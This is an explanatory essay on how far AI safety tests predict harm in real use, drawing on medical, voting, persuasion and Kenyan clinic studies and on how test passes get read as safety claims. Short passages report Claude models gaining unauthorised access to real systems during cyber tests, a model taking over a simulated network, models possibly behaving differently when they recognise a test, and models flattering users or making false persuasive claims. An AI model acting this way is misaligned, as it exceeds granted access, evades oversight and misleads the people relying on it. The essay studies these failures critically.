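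Selbst and colleagues wrote about fairness, but their reasoning also applies to safety whenever harm depends on what a person does with a model's answer.

### When the setting changes

A tester who included the judges in the study would still have studied only one court, and even another court may differ too much to use the same tool. Selbst and colleagues also describe a portability trap, in which people move a tool that suits one social setting into another. They think programmers are especially prone to this because their profession values reusable code.

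Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). In one of the report's examples, a robot spilling water matters much less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

In a much worse case, Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the airliner's system differed in important ways from the tanker version, that nobody had explained these differences to the airliner's pilots, and that a series of fatal accidents followed.

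The seriousness of an error also depends on the setting. Hiring software that wrongly lets a weak candidate through to an interview wastes a little of the employer's time, while court software that wrongly labels a defendant high-risk may keep an innocent person in jail. Selbst and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone is not enough to decide which errors a tool should avoid, so no single error rate is acceptable everywhere.

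Language models can also fail to adjust when a situation changes. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested whether 12 models would switch to a different action when a short update made it the right one. All of them failed more often on safety questions than on common-sense ones, by an average of 17.4 percentage points.

Still, people retell cases like the 737 MAX because they ended badly, and plenty of products work as well in a new setting as in the old one. Only experiments can show how often test results fail to hold when the setting changes.

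### A benefits adviser that is right 97% of the time

An invented example shows how much can depend on the organisation around a model. Suppose a government department uses an AI adviser to decide whether people qualify for a benefit, and all 100,000 claimants do qualify, so every error is a wrongful refusal. The adviser is right for 98.9% of the 90,000 claimants with regular work, but for only 80% of the 10,000 whose hours and employers keep changing. Overall it is right 97% of the time, and a manager who saw only that figure might well approve it.

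The adviser makes 2,990 errors, and two thirds of them affect a tenth of the claimants. How many get corrected depends on the appeals process. In a department with strong appeals, trained staff check every refusal and correct 90% of the errors within two weeks. Where appeals are weak, claimants have fourteen days to fill in an online form and attach a run of payslips. Claimants with regular work get 60% of the errors in their cases corrected, but those with irregular work often lack the payslips and get only 10% corrected.

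| | Regular work | Irregular work | All claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 990 | 2,000 | 2,990 |
| Uncorrected, strong appeals | 99 | 200 | 299 |
| Uncorrected, weak appeals | 396 | 1,800 | 2,196 |

Both departments use the same model with the same score, but the one with a weak appeals process leaves more than seven times as many people without the money. Of these people, 82% have irregular work. Some will fall behind on the rent or borrow at high interest, and back payments won't restore a home lost before the department admits its mistake.

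Weak appeals also hide the damage. Suppose each department counts an answer as wrong only when an appeal overturns it. The department with strong appeals records 2,691 errors and reports that its adviser is 97.3% accurate. The department with weak appeals records 794 errors and reports 99.2%, so the department that does more harm has the better statistics. If that department trains the next version on its own records, the model will be trained to treat most of the wrongful refusals as correct.

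Dobbe's 2022 chapter helps explain this failure. He lists four things that anyone who controls a process needs: a goal with safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. The department has the power to correct its errors but can't observe most of them.

A more accurate adviser might make things worse. Suppose the department with strong appeals buys an upgrade that is right 98% of the time and makes only 2,000 errors. Because the upgrade is so accurate, managers dismiss most of the staff who check refusals, and the remaining staff catch half of the errors. That leaves 1,000 people without their money, up from 299. The original adviser could also do damage if it were moved, unchanged, to a seaside town where 40% of claimants have irregular work, because it would be right only 91.3% of the time there.

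An institute's tests for hacking skills or help with weapons would not reveal any of this, because an adviser can mistakenly refuse someone's claim without having any dangerous ability. But a test that scored the adviser separately on claimants with irregular work would have revealed part of it, the 80%.

The number of people in each group who stay without money is the number of claimants times the error rate times the share of errors that nobody corrects. For claimants with irregular work and weak appeals, that is 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.90, or 1,800. A test of the model can estimate the error rate, but the other two numbers depend on who applies and how the department treats them.

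Similar harm occurred in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a system that classified people by risk wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles, and Dobbe also mentions forced divorces and suicides. He argues that a proper safety analysis would have led to legal protection and due process for families who disputed a decision.

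The scandal is strong evidence that an institution can turn errors into lasting harm. It is weaker evidence that tests on a model would miss such harm, because a competent test might have detected the algorithms' discrimination by ethnicity and income.

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that Britain risks deploying AI across public services faster than it can properly evaluate it, according to *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026).

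### Abilities that a model lacks everywhere

In May 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, and sometimes by changing the product or how people deploy it. He thinks choosing well takes skill and that blanket statements against either approach are unhelpful. This is a claim about where to fix problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of it, since they also say that testing and training models is not useless.

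Passing a test can still be good evidence that a model is safe in use if the test shows that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon in any realistic setting, nobody needs to test it for that risk separately in a school, a benefits office and a terrorist's flat. Writers on AI safety call this an inability argument. GPT-4 may once have been an example. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argued that only the applications of a model can be unsafe, but still thought early outside testing had shown that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways in any product that was not already dangerous without it.

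The logic is sound, but it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails a test a hundred times might still succeed with different prompts or tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biology scores, for example, depended heavily on whether it had software tools. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) question how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands the models.

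As models improve, testers can also rule out fewer dangers by arguing that the models lack the ability to cause them. Testers could once plausibly say that no model could take over a company's network by itself, but not after Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated, undefended network. For that danger, safety now depends on the product's safeguards, who has access and how well organisations defend their networks. The case for a model's safety therefore has to rest more and more on how people deploy it.

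### Connecting tests of models with safety in use

McDermid and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, want to combine "upstream" work to make a general-purpose model safe with "downstream" work, the traditional safety engineering that examines a product in its setting. A humanoid robot in a care home might need limits on the force it can use when it touches frail residents. In a factory, the most important safeguard might be a way for maintenance workers to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

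They suggest that upstream testers identify general ways models go wrong, and that people who know a particular setting then work out what each would cause there. For example, models often do worse on cases that differ from their training data. An engineer could ask whether a self-driving car trained in France would misread German road signs and take a dangerous path. In the benefits adviser's case, an institute might report that the underlying model becomes unreliable when records are incomplete. The department could then realise that people with irregular work tend to have incomplete ones, and check their claims by hand.

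Joint work would also help with common mode failures, in which several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose the department replaces its human checkers with a second AI model, which is also right for 80% of claimants with irregular work. If its errors were unrelated to the adviser's, it would catch 1,600 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals. If the two models were trained on much the same data, they might make the same mistakes, and the second might catch almost none. An institute that tests many companies' models could notice shared weaknesses much more easily than a benefits department could.

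McDermid and colleagues outline an overall safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. One part would cover the general-purpose model and draw on test results and red teaming. Other parts would cover any version adapted for a particular purpose, the wider system of people and machines, and ethical questions such as who bears the risks. A good result for the model would support the case but could not replace the other parts.

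This is still a research proposal, and by its own account the links between the parts need a lot of work. Engineers already find it difficult to analyse a component without knowing how it will be used. A carmaker might fit the same electric motor to each wheel or put a single one on the rear axle, and covering every arrangement is harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

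Safety engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, whereas attempts to get round the safeguards of AI models have succeeded at rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such a high failure rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used. A safeguard that fails one time in five is intolerable if nothing else keeps an attacker from a weapon, but it may hardly matter in a product that sorts holiday photographs.

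### How much a pass can tell us

Passing a test cannot by itself establish that a model is safe in use. Kroll and colleagues call good benchmark results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. How much a pass shows depends on the kind of harm. When a harm requires a rare ability, a thorough search that fails to find the ability is evidence against that harm in every setting, although someone with better tools may later find it. But a pass on a dangerous-capability test is almost no evidence about harms that come from ordinary mistakes and the way an organisation handles them. Even an accurate error rate is only part of what is needed to estimate those harms.

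Critics also see some value in testing. *Safety first?* says that there are valuable tests to do in a laboratory. Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that current methods "can provide useful insights". *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by All Tech Is Human, notes that AISI does not aim to designate any system as safe. The argument from context is therefore a stronger objection to treating a pass as proof that a product is safe than to what AISI says about its own tests.

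## What do studies find when test scores are compared with real use?

Leaving ordinary users out of tests would matter little if models did almost as well with those users as they do in the tests. External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the test. Some of the best measurements of it come from medicine, where researchers can test a model alone on a set of cases and then give the same cases to people who can use the model.

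### Medical advice from a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues made this comparison with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

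Participants imagined having the problem, chose a response and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, and ran a version in which a second model played the patient.

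| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | a little under half | about the same as people using a model |

People using a model did far worse than the model did alone. They also named a relevant condition less often than people without a model, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The two groups showed no clear difference in choosing a response, and most participants chose the wrong one.

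The transcripts show that good answers were lost at two points. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 66% of the time in conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants then had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were right, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

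The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors expect patients to leave things out, so they ask questions to fill the gaps. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. When Bean and colleagues tested the models alone, someone had already taken the history and written it down, so the 94.9% measures how well a model does after most of a doctor's questioning is over.

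Cheaper tests did not predict how well real people did. The researchers scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among people. Simulated patients were little better as predictors. They tended to get a scenario either always right or always wrong, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people. This negative result is important because developers like simulated users, which cost almost nothing.

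The study is limited because its participants weren't ill and were each paid £2.25 to take part. A frightened person with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or much less so. The size of the gap also depends greatly on what is measured. It is at least 60 percentage points for naming a condition but only about 12 for choosing a response. The response matters more for safety, since someone who goes to hospital without knowing what is wrong will still see a doctor. The models alone chose the wrong response 44% of the time, so testing them without users would already have given good reason for concern if the testers had scored the response.

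Doctors can also gain little from using AI, despite their medical training. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model only marginally outperformed doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than either group of doctors.

Exams can also make a model look worse than it is, so a poor score may need as much checking as a good one. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, advised people in more than half of the emergencies to see someone within a day or two instead of going straight to an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-tested reported failures of this kind. It compared exam-style questions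 with messages like those patients write, which had no fixed choices and no instructions about the test, and concluded that some of the measured failure came from the format of the questions.

### One answer, different people

Participants in the medical study told the models too little about themselves, and the people who grade a model's answers may also know too little about the person who will act on those answers. For example, a model might suggest skipping breakfast to someone who asks how to lose weight quickly. Most healthy adults could try that safely, but a person who injects insulin might pass out.

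*Safe for Whom?*, published in December 2025, measured how much this matters. The researchers used Reddit posts to create common questions about health and money, then collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with the client's profile.

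Without the profile, the typical score was 5 (safe). With it, the same answers scored only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, while the score for clients of low vulnerability stayed at 5 or rose to 6. The average did not show the danger to one group, and neither did the overall accuracy of the invented benefits adviser.

Real users often mention their circumstances, and a model told about the insulin may not suggest skipping breakfast. The researchers tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the client to the question. In one version they chose the facts that professionals considered most important for safety, and in the other the facts people said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully eliminated the gap.

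This is weaker evidence than the medical study, because nobody followed the advice and no human graded it. The researchers refined their instructions to o3, the judge, by reading its reasoning, but they did not systematically compare its scores with experts' scores. After reading about a client's debts and illness, o3 may mark an answer down just because the profile sounds alarming. The researchers take the fact that the pattern held for all three models and both subjects as some sign that the judge is reliable. But o3 scored everything, so a bias in its scoring would have produced the same consistency. The study makes a good case that graders need to know about users, but the two-point drop could be very different with another judge.

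### Wrong deadlines for voters

An answer about how to vote is much easier to grade, since a deadline is either right or wrong. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven chatbots real questions from voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that in October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

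Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four gave such information about 7% of the time on average. When asked about Michigan's fourth congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

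Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through the company's API, which lets other software send questions to a model. It said some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. This difference between a model and a system could change the result completely if, for instance, the public product sent voters to an official website. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar. That is a good reply if the comparison was sound, but the comparison was internal, and NPR's report does not give its size or the number of answers behind any of the error rates.

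The same dispute arose in 2024, when a Meta spokesperson called a test of election answers "meaningless" because it had used an API. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had acknowledged that the public chatbots might behave differently, but noted that many companies build their own apps on these APIs, so voters may get such answers without knowing where they came from. A test through an API can therefore reflect other companies' products fairly well even if it reflects the developer's own chatbot poorly. AISI's tests of models without their safeguards have a similar limitation.

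NPR also tested how chatbots respond to follow-up requests, which a test with one question per conversation would miss. Its reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list of candidates who matched their views, every chatbot except Gemini supplied one.

How testers define and count errors can affect the results as much as the product does. The nonprofit found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers to all its questions. A test of eight models by the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers about the election, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The two tests used different questions and sets of models, but the nearly eightfold difference suggests that the testers also defined errors differently.

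States United's *AI and Elections* found that chatbots' answers had become more accurate but directed voters to their state's official website less than half the time. None of these tests followed any voters, so they don't show how many people acted on a wrong answer or missed a deadline because of one, or how often the same people would have made mistakes using a search engine.

### Persuasion experiments by a state institute

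AISI has measured effects on people directly, in some of the largest experiments of this kind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

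A test that graded only the models' writing would have underestimated how persuasive they were. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model wrote. Persuasiveness also differed between versions of a model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the researchers thought the two were the same size. The newer version also made more false claims.

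Some instructions also made models less accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Anyone who builds a product on a model can write such an instruction, and testing the model under its ordinary settings wouldn't show the instruction's effect.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 14,779 people, that looked at action as well as opinion. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also led to the most action. An institute that measured only opinions could therefore misjudge which models or methods are dangerous.

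The effects also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later set of experiments, compared newer models with groups of people, including world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and found the models more persuasive than every group. A model that talked with people about Save the Children raised their donations by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers. But five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give.

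These are still survey experiments with paid volunteers. Few people may want to spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy outside a survey, and the researchers say that the conditions in which models persuade best are hard to reproduce. If so, the experiments overstate what a single campaign could achieve. But a chatbot might influence people who talk to it every day much more often than it influenced the participants.

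The experiments are evidence against the concern that AISI tests too narrowly. AISI began them before its remit narrowed in February 2025, and its researchers continued to study persuasion afterwards. The first set used models that the public could already use, so AISI did not need early access to study them or to report that more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in one experiment were inaccurate. However, collecting the data for that set took more than five months, and a test before release usually has to finish within weeks.

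### A trial in Kenyan clinics

All the studies so far used invented cases, volunteers or a researcher typing the prompts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on real patients in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, typed their notes into the clinics' record system. For a randomly chosen half of the 103 officers, an AI tool read the notes and warned them about possible mistakes. The tool ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

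Results on a written test would have led people to expect such a tool to help. In August 2025, just after the trial ended, an overlapping team had six experienced physicians grade written answers to 507 Kenyan cases without knowing who had produced them (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*). Five models outscored human clinicians in nine of eleven categories. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5, and the clinicians 2.86. The comparison with the trial is only rough, because GPT-4o was not among the models and the clinicians were doctors, most of them less than a year into their careers, who wrote their answers by hand in a workshop.

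In the trial, the officers with the tool kept better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but their patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

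Part of the explanation is that officers often didn't follow the advice. For the study, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert, and they considered 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the experts thought the officer's decision on whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time. Volunteers in the British study had also failed to act on good suggestions. But even perfect compliance might not have changed the failure rate much, because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinic does, and some get worse for reasons that no tool can influence, such as what happens after they go home.

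An average can also hide cases where the tool mattered a great deal. Michigan Public describes an officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credited the tool and said she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

In a trial, an AI tool for clinicians caused less apparent harm to patients than an earlier review of its advice might have led people to expect. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from the tool's use in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of cases, and 67 of these recommendations entered the clinicians' final notes. The later trial recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. This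 is somewhat reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Simulations suggested that measuring modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Where the gaps come from

Test scores overstate real-world performance in some of these studies and understate it in others, for different reasons. In the British medical study, much of the gap came from how people used the models, which did well when they had all the facts. But the product's design may also have contributed, since a chatbot that asked about the missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation might have got far better results from the same people.

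*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's design affects how much people get out of it. The study gave 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two took people through structured steps, and the third had only minimal instructions. People who used the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Independent clinicians also rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, and about as safe as conversations with the third chatbot. The findings on preparation and confidence rest on self-reports made straight after the conversation, and the study had no group without AI, so it can't show that any of the chatbots was better than preparing without one.

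AISI's comparison with the debaters is the clearest sign of the product's effect. When the researchers made the models reply as slowly and briefly as a person, the models lost their whole advantage over the best-prepared debaters. The Claude dispute also concerned the product, but without published figures for both interfaces, outsiders cannot tell how much difference the safeguards made.

Setting explains more of the gap between test scores and real use in Kenya, where decisions improved on paper but patients' recovery also depended on other things. *Safe for Whom?* points to the user's circumstances, which are also a kind of setting, although its evidence is a model's assessment. Testers create another kind of gap, which improving the model cannot fix, whenever they record something easier to measure than the harm they care about, such as an opinion instead of an action, or agreement with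 guidelines instead of a patient's health.

### Do the findings apply to newer models?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the Kenyan trial ended in July 2025. Both used models that are now far behind the newest ones, so Bean and colleagues' percentages are best read as results for three models in 2024. Newer models may be better at asking questions and noticing when a description is inconsistent, which would narrow the part of the gap between test scores and real use that comes from missing information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but think it unclear whether this will help real users or only widen the gap.

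The findings on newer models are mixed. *Safe for Whom?* found the same pattern in models from 2025, subject to the doubts about its judge. The voting test covered products in use in October 2026, and some of them still got basic deadlines wrong. AISI's later persuasion experiments included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were still more persuasive than people, and their advantage still depended on how much they could write and how fast. This advantage appeared in conversations with people, so an exam would not have revealed it.

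## How does a limited test result become a claim of safety?

Few people who ask a chatbot about a headache or a voting deadline will read an institute's report on the model behind it. They are more likely to hear that a government has tested it. How much that should reassure them depends on what the testers looked for and found. These details can be lost as the news passes from the institute to the developer, and then to ministers, journalists and buyers.

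In a review of its first year, UK AISI wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried a similar disclaimer. But in its review, AISI also asked whether the most powerful models are dangerous and presented its tests as the tools for answering that question. If a test finds nothing alarming, many readers will conclude that the models are not dangerous.

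### What a pass is worth

Some invented numbers show how wrong those readers could be. Suppose an institute tests 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 would cause serious harm in use, each through a single route. The test covers 30% of the routes to harm and catches 80% of the harmful systems whose routes it covers. It wrongly fails 5% of the safe systems.

The test therefore catches 48 of the 200 harmful systems (30% × 80% = 24%). The other 152 pass, along with 760 of the 800 safe systems. Of the 912 systems that pass, 152 are harmful, so a pass lowers the chance of serious harm only from 20% to about 17%.

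A reader who assumes that the test covers every route will think it catches 160 of the 200 harmful systems, leaving 40 among the 800 that pass, or 5%. The true share is almost 12 percentage points higher, and that difference is false assurance. The reader knows exactly how accurate the test is and is wrong only about its coverage.

| What someone believes about a system | Chance of serious harm they should infer |
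|---|---|
| The institute tested it | 20% |
| It passed a test that covers 30% of the routes | 17% |
| It passed a test that covers every route | 5% |
| It failed the test that covers 30% of the routes | 55% |

The institute in this example tested all 1,000 systems, so people learn nothing about a system's safety just from hearing that the institute tested it. The same is largely true of real models, because the institutes cannot block a release after a bad result. News of a test is reassuring only if developers fix the problems that testers find.

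A fail is much more informative than a pass. The 88 systems that fail include 48 harmful ones, so a fail raises the chance of serious harm from 20% to 55%. A narrow test can therefore be well worth running to detect danger, even if a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

The chance of harm after a pass is *h*(1 − *cd*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)], where *h* is the chance of harm before the test, *c* is the coverage, *d* is the share of covered harm that the test catches and *f* is the share of safe systems that fail. If testers raised *d* to 100% without changing the coverage, a pass would lower the chance of harm to 15.6%, compared with 12% if they doubled the coverage and left *d* unchanged.

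Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If this halved *d* to 40%, the chance of harm after a pass would be 19%, barely lower than before the test.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect. A harmful system may have several routes to harm, so the test has more chances to detect it. If each harmful system had two unrelated routes, a system that passed would have a 13% chance of being harmful.

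Nobody knows the value of *c* for any institute's tests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, because people can use it in effectively unlimited ways. Testers can list what they covered, but they can't work out what share of all possible harm that represents.

Even an accurate report can mislead readers if the search behind it was incomplete and they take its findings as the total. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and in August staff found a fourth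 incident among them. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### From the institute to the developer

Developers' documents have mentioned the institutes' tests without announcing that a government has found a model safe, and none of the following examples is an overclaim. Anthropic's document on Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the joint testing. Later documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed vulnerabilities that AISI had found, which is nearly the opposite of certifying the models as safe. Anthropic's assessment of its four cyber incidents mentions AISI's test of Mythos 5 only to note that the test does not cover the incident in question.

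The institutes published their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model's release. Until then, the public could learn that two governments had tested the model, but not what they had found.

A list of vulnerabilities records what the testers found, but not how long they searched or which kinds of harm they never looked for. The list could be short because the model is robust or because the institute had only a few days to test it.

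### Ministers, journalists and buyers

British ministers have sometimes cited a test as reassurance without giving its result. When the Cabinet Office had to explain the missing test of Mythos 5.1, it pointed to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. The AI minister later announced that AISI was testing the latest models, when he could not yet have had its full results.

Neither statement called a model safe, and both mainly addressed whether Britain still had access. The prime minister also had AISI publish its warning about the limits of current safety techniques. A government determined to overstate its tests would have been unlikely to do that. But someone who heard only that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra would have no more reason to trust the model than before.

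Journalists have to choose one or two points from documents that run to dozens of pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several kinds of danger from its models. Most coverage led with the company raising its risk rating from very low to low for misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that a more serious item was Anthropic's disclosure that, for eleven months, its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats.

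Editors can reasonably disagree about which of these was the bigger story. Most led with bad news, so press coverage doesn't always make a model look safer than the evidence does. But it does reduce a document with many separate findings to a single rating, which readers may take as a verdict on the whole.

Buyers at the end of the chain can misunderstand what they are buying even when everyone has told the truth. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and one supplier's brochure truthfully states that a government institute tested the underlying model before its release. A manager ticks the box for independent safety testing on the hospital's purchasing form. But the institute tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and nobody has checked whether the chatbot might give a patient dangerous advice, as one did in the British medical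 study.

Experience may be slow to correct the mistake. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing mismatch between how much people rely on AI and how much the evidence supports. Each satisfactory use encourages people to rely on a product more, while severe failures may be too rare to make them cautious. The paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how often this happens, but the risk is plausible for the hospital, which could receive thousands of good answers before a fatal one.

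### Scores that rise with ability

Even a reader who sees every result may misread a score that has "safety" in its name. In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on designing safety tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as explaining that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". One of the company's examples is a test that counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide. A model that refused every time would get an excellent score but leave people in a crisis without help.

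Sometimes a safety score mostly measures how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. The researchers ranked 26 chat models by general ability, using a single score derived from 12 standard tests, and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

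| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
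| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, American students' maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A developer could therefore expect a better ETHICS or TruthfulQA score from training a more capable model, without any special work on safety. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a developer that published only its TruthfulQA score could report progress while its models became more likely to flatter users.

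Ren and colleagues also found a benchmark whose users ignored its creators' warning. Scores on one set of questions in BBQ, a test of bias, have a 76.8% correlation with general ability. BBQ's creators had clearly presented these questions as a comparison for the part of the test that does measure bias, but Google DeepMind still used them as a safety metric. People could ignore AISI's disclaimer too.

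When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability, a better score is poor evidence that the developer has done anything specifically for safety. The benchmark can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods may well do less harm. The percentages are out of date, as they describe models from 2024 or earlier. The problem also applies less to the institutes' main tests, which look for dangerous abilities. A more capable model is likely to do better at taking over a simulated network, which safety testers count as a worse result.

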